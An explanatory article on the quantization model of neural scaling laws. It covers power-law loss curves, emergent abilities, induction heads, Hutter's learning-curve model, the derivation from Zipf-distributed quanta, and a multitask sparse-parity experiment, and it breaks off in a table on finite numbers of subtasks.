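# The quantization model of neural scaling laws and why loss may fall in discrete steps

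## Smooth loss curves and sudden abilities

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of why neural networks improve at the rate they do as they get larger and train on more data. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, that it has each piece either completely or not at all, and that the smooth improvement researchers measure is the sum of a very large number of small jumps. The name comes from physics, where Max Planck assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. Machine learning also uses "quantization" in an unrelated sense, for storing a network's weights at low numerical precision.

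Two observations motivate the theory. A language model's average error falls smoothly and predictably with scale, but some abilities appear suddenly.

### Scoring a prediction

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses the preceding tokens to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. At each training step, the training program runs the network on a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Researchers then test the network on text they kept out of the training data.

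The score on that test is the cross-entropy loss. If the network gave probability p to the token that followed, the loss on that token is −log2(p) bits. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 1 bit if p is 1/2, and 10 bits if p is 1/1024. A network that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 15.6 bits on every token. A model's loss is the average over many tokens. Many papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. Changing the unit rescales the whole curve but doesn't change its slope on a logarithmic plot.

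### Power laws and the loss floor

A power law relates two quantities through a fixed exponent. For a loss L that falls as the number of parameters N grows, it reads

L = A × N^(−alpha)

with A and alpha constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − alpha × log N, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −alpha. On log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, a power law is therefore a straight line. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−alpha) whether N starts at a thousand or a billion.

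Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found lines of this kind for transformers, the network design behind most modern language models. They trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode vocabulary and position) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Given ample data, the loss fell with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.076). Given a large enough network, it fell with the number of training tokens D as D^(−0.095). These slopes are called scaling exponents, usually written alpha_N for parameters, alpha_D for data and alpha_S for training steps. The network's depth and width hardly mattered for a fixed parameter count.

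With an exponent as small as 0.076, doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 percent (2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95), and a tenfold increase cuts it by 16 percent. Halving the loss requires multiplying the parameters by a factor F where F^(−0.076) = 1/2, so F = 2^(1/0.076), or roughly 9,000. The same calculation for data gives about 1,500 times the tokens.

The 2020 values are out of date. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, found that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. This overturned the advice Kaplan and colleagues had drawn from their fits, which was to use most extra computing power for bigger networks. Exponents also vary with the setting, enough that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

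A pure power law also has a flaw at its far end, since it heads for zero and the loss on real text cannot. After the words "she ordered a", several continuations are possible, and even an ideal predictor could only give each its true probability. The average loss of that ideal predictor is the entropy of the text. As a model's probabilities approach the true ones, its loss sinks toward this value from above, a limit that *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the floor must lie above zero, but they saw no sign that their models were getting near it and left it out of their formulas. The Chinchilla paper put it in:

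L = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

Here E is the floor, the second term is the cost of having only N parameters, and the third is the cost of training on only D tokens. The fitted floor was 1.69 nats, a value that *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists in its comparison of earlier fits. Excess loss is the total minus the floor, and it is the part that follows the power law. (*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls it the reducible loss.)

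A total loss that includes a floor bends away from a straight line on log-log axes. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a fit without the floor can easily understate an exponent by a factor of more than two. The factor of 9,000 above also has limited application because it comes from a formula with no floor, and no number of extra parameters can halve a loss that is already less than twice the floor.

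*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recounts how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. The Chinchilla formula has a weaker forecasting record. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than the ones used for the fit and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The exact formula is therefore much more open to argument than the smoothness of the curve, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes test loss as falling smoothly and predictably with compute, data and parameters.

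Power laws also appear in text itself. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank among the most common words, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. A few words make up much of any text, and a very large number of rare words make up the rest. Barkeshli and colleagues report a popular suggestion that the power law in the loss comes from power laws already present in the data, but their own experiments suggest that power laws in the data aren't required.

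### Abilities and mechanisms that appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of sudden changes in ability that smooth loss curves give no reason to expect. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of performance against scale, the score stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises sharply, so extending the curve for the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

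One example is an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion parameters, so the size at which an ability appears depends on more than the ability itself. Researchers dispute how much of such a jump is real and how much comes from marking each answer only as right or wrong.

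Each point on such a plot is a different finished model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found an abrupt change within single training runs and tied it to a mechanism called the induction head. An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its probability. If the name "Dursley" has already occurred, as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "D" the two heads make "urs" more likely. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones.

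To find when this mechanism forms, Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from extra context. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, which was perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the run for the large models. Single-layer networks, which cannot fit the two-part mechanism, never formed the heads and never gained much from longer context.

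Two changes happening at the same time is weak evidence that one caused the other, especially in the large models, since the team had only 15 training snapshots for some of them. Two experiments provide stronger evidence. When the team altered the architecture so that one layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer networks gained the ability and deeper networks gained it earlier. When they switched off the induction heads in small attention-only networks, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared, but for large models the evidence is still correlational.

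Other groups have since seen the same abrupt formation of induction heads in small transformers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on an artificial task dropped suddenly to nearly zero as the heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues worked out that, in a simplified setting, the time until the heads form grows with the square of the context length.

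The change is large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, which Olsson and colleagues found flattens steadily everywhere else in training. A similar irregularity may be visible across model sizes. Kaplan and colleagues noted a conspicuous lump in their plot of loss against compute at the transition from one-layer to two-layer networks, and they left the one-layer networks out of the fit. Induction heads need more than one layer, so they may explain this lump too, though nobody had yet described them in 2020.

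### Many small drops in one smooth curve

The rest of the curve is smooth partly because a single ability can have too small an effect on the average loss to be visible. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 100,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens by 5 bits. The average loss then falls by only 0.00005 bits. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that runs differing only in their seed, the random starting point of training, differ in loss by roughly 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits, which is several hundred times as much. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve". The emergence of induction heads is visible on the curve because text contains so much repetition.

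Averaging also hides changes in opposite directions. While induction heads were forming, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter book. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

A smooth average and abrupt parts can therefore coexist, but this does not explain what the parts are or why they should be abrupt. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) notes that a smoothly falling cross-entropy does not explain why the jumps happen. Neel Nanda had offered a conjecture the year before in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022). Grokking is when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and suddenly, starts to get new ones right. The post describes phase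 changes, in which the loss on a particular task sits on a plateau, drops quickly and levels off. Nanda guessed that every circuit, meaning a group of components that together carry out one computation, forms in this way. A large model contains many circuits that form at different times, and its loss curve would be the sum of all their small drops.

The proposed reason for the abruptness is that the parts of a circuit are of little use alone. Neither half of the induction mechanism lowers the loss much without the other, so at first training pushes only weakly toward either. Once both exist in rough form, improving one makes the other more useful, and progress accelerates until the circuit is complete.

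The evidence came mostly from toy problems. Nanda and Lieberum trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers and split its loss into six parts, one for each digit of the answer. Each part had its own sudden drop, and the order of the drops changed from run to run. Fifteen-digit addition gave sixteen drops. When a network had to learn ten simple rules of equal difficulty, the ten drops came at about the same time. Drops that coincide make one bigger drop, so a long gradual decline requires them to be spread out.

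Nanda labelled this part of the post speculative and wrote that it could easily be wrong. It also does not explain the main puzzle, which is why the loss follows a power law. Small drops can add up to almost any falling curve. If they were all the same size and came at even intervals, the loss would fall in a straight line on ordinary axes, which it does not. To produce a power law, the drops have to shrink or become less frequent at one particular rate. Nanda suggested that scaling laws might reflect the statistics of how circuits are distributed, but did not say what the distribution was. The following year, Michaud and colleagues proposed one with the same form as Zipf's law.

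## How discrete skills could add up to a power law

Zipf-like frequencies had already produced a power-law learning curve two years earlier, in a much simpler setting. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest model whose error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent as small as those of neural networks. In standard statistical theory, the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters typically falls as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1) when data is plentiful, where D is the number of training examples and the exponent depends on how errors are scored. Kaplan and colleagues had measured a much slower decline, D^(−0.095). Hutter conjectured that exponents this small require data of unlimited complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

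### A learner that only memorises

In Hutter's model, every example carries one feature, and every feature has one correct label. The features could be words that the learner has to sort into classes. There are infinitely many features, and feature k appears in a share p_k of all examples. The learner is a lookup table that stores the label of each feature in the training data and repeats it whenever the feature comes up again. If a feature was absent from the training data, the learner counts as wrong. A single example is therefore enough to learn a feature completely, and examples of other features don't help.

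The chance that feature k is missing from D random training examples is (1 − p_k)^D. The learner makes a mistake on the next example if that example carries feature k, which has probability p_k, and feature k was missing from the training data. Adding up over all features gives the expected error:

error = sum over all k of p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

Each term in the sum decays roughly as e^(−D × p_k). It stays close to its starting value while D is far below 1/p_k and has almost vanished once D is several times 1/p_k. The terms for common features vanish before those for rare ones, so the shape of the whole curve depends on how many features there are at each frequency.

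If there are only m features and all are equally common, every term in the error shrinks at the same rate, and the error falls exponentially with the amount of data D, as e^(−D/m). If instead p_k, the frequency of the kth most common feature, is proportional to k^−(alpha+1), with alpha above zero, the error falls as D^(−alpha/(alpha+1)). An alpha of 0.1 gives an exponent of 1/11, or about 0.091, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured. Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank also give a power law in D, but its exponent is 1, about ten times too large for language models. Because a power law in D is fairly easy to get, the small exponent, rather than the power law itself, suggests Zipf-like frequencies in this model.

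Hutter also took word frequencies from the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a collection of files for testing text compression. More than half of the distinct words occur only once. The learning curve for classifying these words followed a power law reasonably well at first and then fell faster, because the learner eventually runs out of new words.

Some of the simplifications are harmless. Random label errors, for example, add a floor to the loss and an extra term that shrinks as 1/D (for squared error), but the Zipf power law remains. Hutter still called the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", although he believed it captured a true reason why loss scales with data. He didn't know whether the relation between the two exponents would hold outside the model, and he left out model size and computing power. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional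 data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses his model as the starting point for a theory of data with hidden hierarchical structure.

### Three hypotheses about quanta

Michaud and colleagues call Hutter's model arguably the closest earlier work to their own. They keep its all-or-nothing learning and Zipf-like frequencies but replace its features with quanta, indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, such as the addition needed to continue the text "2534 + 7261 =". Because a quantum for addition covers every sum, while an entry in a lookup table covers only one input, the theory is a more plausible description of networks that generalise.

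The paper states the theory as three hypotheses, which it calls informal conjectures:

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Scaling up adds further quanta from the same ordered list, which the paper calls the Q Sequence.
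3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The first hypothesis describes a network with billions of parameters as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each quantum it has learned. The second reduces that string to a single number, n, because a network with n quanta must have the first n on the list. A larger network then has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus more. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this could be wrong, and that scaling might completely change what networks learn.

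### The loss after n quanta

The third hypothesis gives the k-th quantum a use frequency of

p_k = k^−(alpha+1) / zeta(alpha+1)

where zeta(alpha+1) stands for the infinite sum 1 + 2^−(alpha+1) + 3^−(alpha+1) + …, and dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to 1. The sum is finite only if alpha is above zero. For alpha = 0.4, the value in the paper's main toy experiment, it comes to about 3.11. The most common quantum then matters for 32 percent of predictions, the second for 12 percent, the tenth for 1.3 percent and the hundredth for 0.05 percent. The list never ends, which is an assumption of its own. With a finite list the power law would eventually break down, as it did for Hutter's book.

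Because these frequencies add up to 1, each prediction uses exactly one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene, and call predictions that depend on several quanta polygenic. The average loss is easy to compute when predictions are monogenic, since it is the sum of the losses on each quantum's predictions, weighted by how common those predictions are.

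The derivation also assumes that every quantum brings an equal benefit. On the predictions that use it, the loss is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every k. Usefulness for lowering the loss depends on both the frequency and the benefit of a quantum, so with equal benefits the order of usefulness is simply the order of frequency. A network that has learned the first n quanta has the loss

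L_n = a × (p_1 + … + p_n) + b × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Every prediction costs at least a, and those with a missing quantum cost b − a more. The same formula can therefore take the form

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Here a is the floor and the rest is the excess loss, which equals b − a multiplied by the share of predictions whose quantum is missing. The last step is to estimate that share. For large n, the sum of k^−(alpha+1) over all k above n is close to the area under the curve x^−(alpha+1) from n to infinity, and that area is n^−alpha / alpha. So

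L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (alpha × zeta(alpha+1)) × n^−alpha

and the excess loss is proportional to n^−alpha. The exponent is smaller by 1 than the one in the frequencies because the missing quanta are numerous. Roughly n of them have frequencies of the same order as p_n, and n × n^−(alpha+1) is n^−alpha. The area is a good stand-in for the sum even at small n. For alpha = 0.4 and n = 10, it puts the missing share at 0.32, and adding up the actual terms gives 0.31.

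### Unequal benefits and dependent quanta

The assumption of equal benefit is easy to doubt, and the paper's appendix tries two alternatives. One sets the loss before learning at −log(p_k) and the loss afterwards at zero. This would be right if each quantum concerned one particular token and a network without it could only guess tokens at their overall frequencies, which would make the loss higher on rarer tokens. The excess loss is then n^−alpha times the sum of a constant and a multiple of log n. Michaud and colleagues call the logarithmic correction small, and it does become irrelevant for very large n, but it fades slowly. For alpha = 0.4, the slope of their formula is only about 0.30 around n = 1,000 and 0.34 around n = 1,000,000, so reading alpha off such a curve would give too low a value.

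The other alternative also starts from a loss of −log(p_k), but learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right answer by the same factor for every quantum. Learning any quantum therefore lowers the loss on the samples that need it by the same amount, the logarithm of that factor, even though the losses before and after differ between quanta. The derivation only needs these reductions to be equal, so the result is a plain n^−alpha plus a constant.

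A steeper trend in the savings would change the exponent. If the saving from the k-th quantum were proportional to k^−0.2, the terms in the tail would fall as k^−1.6 instead of k^−1.4, and the excess loss would fall as n^−0.6 instead of n^−0.4. The slope of a loss curve therefore depends on both the frequencies of the quanta and the savings from them, so the slope alone isn't enough to determine either.

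The derivation uses one quantum per prediction, but the algebra also works when several quanta each lower the loss on the same prediction by a fixed amount. Each learned quantum then lowers the average loss by that amount times its frequency, so the excess loss is still a sum over the missing quanta. This no longer holds when the benefit of one quantum depends on whether the network has learned another.

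The theory rules this out by treating the quanta as independent. A network can then learn any quantum at any time, so only frequency affects the order. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might make more sense, and Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) use one in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their version, the network next learns the available quantum with the highest ratio of use frequency to difficulty, and difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. Computing x^8, for instance, may be much easier to learn if the network first learns squaring and then applies it repeatedly. They arrive at the same n^−alpha if the network has learned the n most common quanta and each missing quantum adds about the same amount to the loss when it is needed.

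### Where the power law comes from

The derivation gets a power law for the loss mainly from the hypothesis that the frequencies of the quanta follow one. If all quanta were equally common, each one learned would lower the loss by the same amount, so the loss would fall linearly with n. If frequencies fell exponentially with rank, the excess loss would also fall exponentially with n. A power law in n therefore needs a power law in the frequencies (or in frequency times benefit), which Michaud and colleagues assume without deriving it.

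Minniti and colleagues give a partial explanation of why the use frequencies of quanta might follow a power law. They arrange quanta in levels, with general skills such as identifying a noun phrase at the bottom and specialised ones such as fixing a particular kind of programming error higher up. Higher levels contain more quanta, but each is used less often. If, for example, the total number of quanta doubles with each level while the typical use frequency falls by a factor of 2.64 (2^1.4), then frequency falls as rank^−1.4. This is a power law corresponding to alpha = 0.4, even though both the number of quanta and their frequency change exponentially with level. The explanation still assumes that the two rates of change keep the same relationship over many levels, an assumption Minniti and colleagues describe as intentionally coarse.

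### From parameters, data and training steps to n

Researchers can't directly measure n, the number of quanta a network has learned. They control the network's size, its data and the length of its training, so the theory has to include how each of these limits n.

The rule for parameters is the simplest. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta. Substituting this for n makes the excess loss proportional to N^−alpha, so the parameter exponent alpha_N equals alpha, and the unknown C affects only the height of the curve. If the number of parameters needed for the k-th quantum instead grew as k^0.5, the first n quanta would need a number of parameters proportional to n^1.5, and alpha_N would drop to alpha/1.5.

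For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a quantum only if at least tau training examples use it, where tau is the same for every quantum. They point out that networks which show grokking on algorithmic tasks have thresholds of this kind. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k that use quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D × p_n = tau. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(alpha+1), n is proportional to (D/tau)^(1/(alpha+1)). The excess loss is proportional to n^−alpha, and therefore to D^(−alpha/(alpha+1)), so the data exponent alpha_D is alpha/(alpha+1).

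Suppose alpha = 0.4, tau = 100 and there are a million training examples. A quantum needs a use frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 to be learned, and about 320 quanta qualify. Ten times as much data lowers the required frequency to 1 in 100,000 and raises the number of quanta to about 1,660, a factor of 5.2. The excess loss falls to 52 percent of its original value. Ten times as many parameters would instead allow ten times as many quanta and reduce the excess loss to 40 percent. Data has the smaller exponent because each further quantum is rarer than the last, so learning it requires more training examples in total, but it uses the same number of parameters.

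The formula for alpha_D is the same as in Hutter's model, which in effect uses a threshold of 1. A higher threshold doesn't change the exponent but makes the curve less noisy. With a threshold of 1, whether a rare feature gets into the training data depends largely on luck. A feature that appears once on average is missing from 37 percent of training sets. The chance that a feature is present rises from 10 to 90 percent as its average number of appearances rises from 0.1 to 2.3, a factor of about 22 in frequency.

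With a threshold of 100, luck matters much less. The number of relevant examples varies between training sets by about the square root of its average, or 10 for an average of 100. The doubtful quanta are now those that average between about 87 and 113 relevant examples, a range of a factor of 1.3 in frequency. For alpha = 0.4, this corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in rank, compared with 9 for the threshold of 1. A network will therefore learn nearly the same quanta from two training sets of the same size and reach nearly the same loss.

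Hutter's curves would still have some noise even with a threshold. He scores the learner on one new example at a time, so in a single run its error on each example is either 0 or 1. If the average error is 1 percent, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. Hutter shows that a running average over all the examples so far removes most of this noise without changing the exponent.

The rule for training steps follows from how fast a network learns each quantum. Each step adjusts the parameters in a direction averaged over many examples, and only a share p_k of those examples contribute to learning quantum k. If they all contribute equally, the time to learn the quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. Minniti and colleagues derive the same relation from the equations of gradient descent, the standard training method, for quanta of equal difficulty. If the first quantum takes T steps, the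 n-th takes T × n^(alpha+1). A network that learns all the quanta in parallel has therefore learned n = (S/T)^(1/(alpha+1)) of them after S steps, and the step exponent alpha_S is again alpha/(alpha+1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this value is usually too low.

The threshold rule applies to networks that go through a limited training set many times, where the amount of data can limit learning before training time does. Large language models have typically used most of their text only once, so more data means more training steps, and the step rule determines the data exponent. Both rules give the same exponent, alpha/(alpha+1).

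The theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits, so the number of quanta a network learns depends only on whichever is scarcer. If data is the bottleneck, a larger network would do no better. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, larger networks learn more efficiently from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that blends the two limits.

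### How small the steps become

If a network gains its quanta one at a time, the loss must fall in steps. Their size follows from the formulas above. Learning the next quantum removes (b − a) × p_(n+1) from an excess loss of (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …). For large n the ratio of the two is close to n^−(alpha+1) divided by n^−alpha / alpha, which is alpha/n. Each quantum therefore lowers the excess loss by a fraction of about alpha/n. These are the values for alpha = 0.4, worked out from the formulas, with the excess loss as a share of its starting value b − a:

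| Quanta learned | Excess loss remaining | Drop from the next quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.04% |

The first few steps would be obvious on any plot. After 100 quanta, a step is less than half a percent of the excess loss, and after 1,000 it is far too small to see. The curve then looks smooth, even though the loss still falls in discrete steps.

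On log-log axes, the steps follow a straight line. Going from n to n + 1 quanta moves the curve right by about 1/n (in natural logarithms) and down by about alpha/n. The width and height of the steps shrink at the same rate, so the average slope stays at −alpha. Both the shrinking steps and the constant slope come from the power law in the frequencies of the quanta.

The steps would be smaller still in a language model. If alpha were 0.076, the parameter exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the most common quantum would account for only about 7 percent of the starting excess loss. If each quantum reduced the loss by 5 bits on the predictions that use it, each step from about the eleventh quantum onward would lower the average loss by less than 0.03 bits, which is roughly how much Kaplan and colleagues' training runs differed by chance. Even a network with a billion quanta would have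 about a fifth of its excess loss left.

Real networks learn each skill gradually, which further smooths the steps in the overall loss. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 small logic problems that occurred at different frequencies. The loss on each problem dropped sharply at a different time, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop on the median problem.

Induction heads fit less easily into this account. If usefulness alone set the order, as in the original theory, a quantum useful enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve should have appeared near the beginning of training, not after billions of tokens. The delay may come from the difficulty of forming both halves of the mechanism, which Minniti and colleagues' ratio of frequency to difficulty allows for.

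A network that learned everything gradually would also produce a smooth average loss, so the overall curve can't confirm that the steps exist. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. Testing it requires measuring the loss separately on the predictions that use each quantum, which is easiest on artificial tasks where the experimenter chooses the quanta in advance.

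## A toy test with many parity problems

Michaud and colleagues built such a task out of parity problems. The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of the bits at only a few positions, which are the same for every string. The learner has to work out which positions these are from examples with correct answers.

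Suppose the answer depends only on positions 2, 4 and 7 of the string 1011001010. These hold 0, 1 and 1, which makes two ones, so the answer is 0. Changing the bit at position 7 leaves a single one and turns the answer into 1. Changing the bit at position 3 does not affect the answer.

Parity suits a theory of all-or-nothing skills because knowing only some of the positions doesn't help. A learner that has found positions 2 and 4 but not 7 can't do better than guessing, since the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the answer changes with it. Its loss is 1 bit per string, the same as if it knew nothing. Once it has found all three positions, the loss can fall to 0. In most tasks, partial knowledge does help. If the answer were the majority value of the three bits instead of their parity, each bit would match the answer 75 percent of the time, and a learner could improve position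 by position.

### Five hundred problems in one dataset

Multitask sparse parity mixes many of these problems. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that 1 identifies the problem to solve. The remaining bits, called task bits, form the string. Each problem, or subtask, has its own relevant positions in that string.

In a small version with three subtasks, the control bits 010 in the input 010 1011001010 select subtask 2. If subtask 2 uses positions 2, 4 and 7 of the remaining string, which hold 0, 1 and 1, the answer is 0. Changing the control bits to 100 selects subtask 1. If subtask 1 uses positions 1, 3 and 9, which all hold a 1, the answer is 1.

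The main experiment had 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and 3 randomly chosen relevant positions per subtask. The task bits were random. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with alpha = 0.4, so the frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^−1.4. Subtask 1 made up 34.5 percent of inputs, while subtask 500 appeared about once in 17,400 inputs. Memorising inputs would not have helped, because 100 task bits allow about 10^30 strings.

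This dataset satisfies nearly every assumption in the derivation of the power law. All predictions are monogenic, since each input belongs to one subtask. Solving any subtask saves 1 bit on each of its inputs. The subtasks are equally hard because they differ only in which positions count. But Michaud and colleagues couldn't design the dataset to guarantee how the networks would behave. A network might have solved many subtasks badly instead of a few well, or learned them in an order unrelated to their frequency.

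The networks were simple, with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons between input and output. Each neuron multiplies every input bit by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With 600 input bits, each neuron has about 600 parameters, and a whole network has about 6,000 to 300,000.

Three such neurons are enough for one subtask. Let s be the number of ones at the relevant positions, and let r(x) stand for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output can then be

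r(s) − 2 × r(s − 1) + 2 × r(s − 2)

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. That is the parity. To keep the three neurons at 0 on every other subtask, each needs a strongly negative constant that a positive weight on the right control bit cancels. A network built entirely this way would need the same number of neurons for every subtask, as the theory assumes for quanta, though trained networks may find something more economical.

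Michaud and colleagues trained their networks for 200,000 steps with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. To study the effect of the number of parameters, they trained networks of different widths on 20,000 new random examples at each step. Each batch contained about 6,900 examples of subtask 1 but on average only one of subtask 500. To study the effect of training steps, they tracked the loss during a single such run.

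To test how loss changes with the amount of data, they used a network wide enough that its size wasn't the limit. They trained it on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, going through each set many times, and recorded the test loss at its lowest point, a practice called early stopping. The smallest training set would contain about 3,450 examples of subtask 1, five or six of subtask 100 and quite possibly none of subtask 500. The largest would contain nearly 290 of subtask 500.

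### A smooth average with abrupt parts

On log-log axes, the average loss fell roughly along a straight line as parameters, data or training steps increased. During training, however, the loss on a single subtask stayed on a plateau, then dropped, then levelled off near zero, a shape that Michaud and colleagues call a reverse S. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the average loss declined smoothly.

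The comparison between finished networks is more informative, because it tests how networks divide up a limited capacity. Networks learned each subtask only above a rough threshold in width, and there was a similar threshold in the number of training examples. A small network therefore solved common subtasks and did no better than guessing on rare ones, although the dataset alone didn't rule out partly learning all 500. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes the same pattern of separate transitions and analyses the task with a simplified model that has exact solutions.

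The number of subtasks learned also grew with the amount of data D roughly as the theory predicts, in proportion to D^(1/(alpha+1)), for several values of alpha. For alpha = 0.4, this means 500 times as much data lets a network learn about 85 times as many subtasks.

The parity task gives one reason to expect a data threshold. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100, and any wrong choice gives the right answer on a random string half the time. On average, about 158 wrong choices would still fit all the data after 10 examples of a subtask, but only 0.005 would after 25. An ideal learner would therefore go from unable to identify the right positions to almost sure of them within a narrow range of examples. Networks don't search this way, so their threshold may be far higher, but the calculation shows that a threshold needn't be an artefact of the training method.

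The curves for parameters were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random initial weights may influence which subtasks it learns. If so, two networks that have each learned n subtasks may have learned different ones, and the second hypothesis is only approximately true even in this toy test. The smoother data curves don't count against this, because every run in that experiment used the same seed and network size.

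### Where the exponents differ from the theory

For alpha = 0.4, the theory predicts a scaling exponent of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for both data and training steps. The measured exponent for steps was about 0.45. At that rate, ten times as many steps would cut the loss by 65 percent instead of the predicted 48 percent.

To find the cause, Michaud and colleagues measured how long individual subtasks took to learn, counting a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits. The theory assumes that the number of steps is proportional to 1/p_k, but it was closer to proportional to p_k^−0.81. A subtask ten times as rare took only about 6.5 times as long.

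The choice of Adam may partly explain this. The 1/p_k rule comes from plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's adjustment by the typical size of its recent adjustments, so it can partly make up for the weak signal from a rare subtask. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a more extreme case with two parity problems, one ten times as rare as the other. With Adam, the rare problem took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common one.

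Faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of the discrepancy. If the time to learn subtask k grows as p_k^−0.81, and p_k is proportional to k^−1.4, then the time grows as k^1.134. After S steps the network has learned a number of subtasks proportional to S^(1/1.134). The excess loss is then proportional to S^(−0.4/1.134), or S^−0.35, and an exponent of 0.35 is still well below 0.45.

### The effect of a list that ends

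Much of the remaining difference could come from the number of quanta. The derivation assumes infinitely many, while the experiment had 500. Once a network has learned all 500, its excess loss is zero, whereas a true power law never reaches zero. On log-log axes, the ideal curve therefore bends downwards, starting long before the network has learned them all.

The size of this effect is a matter of arithmetic. After n subtasks, the share of inputs whose subtask is missing is approximately proportional to n^−0.4 − 500^−0.4. The second term is what the infinite list would contribute beyond subtask 500. The slope of the curve at n, ignoring the minus sign, is then

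0.4 / (1 − (n/500)^0.4)

which is always above 0.4. The table compares the two cases. Its values come from the formulas and not from the experiment, and the excess loss is a share of its starting value.

| Subtasks learned | Excess loss, infinite list | Excess loss, 500 subtasks | Slope, 500 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
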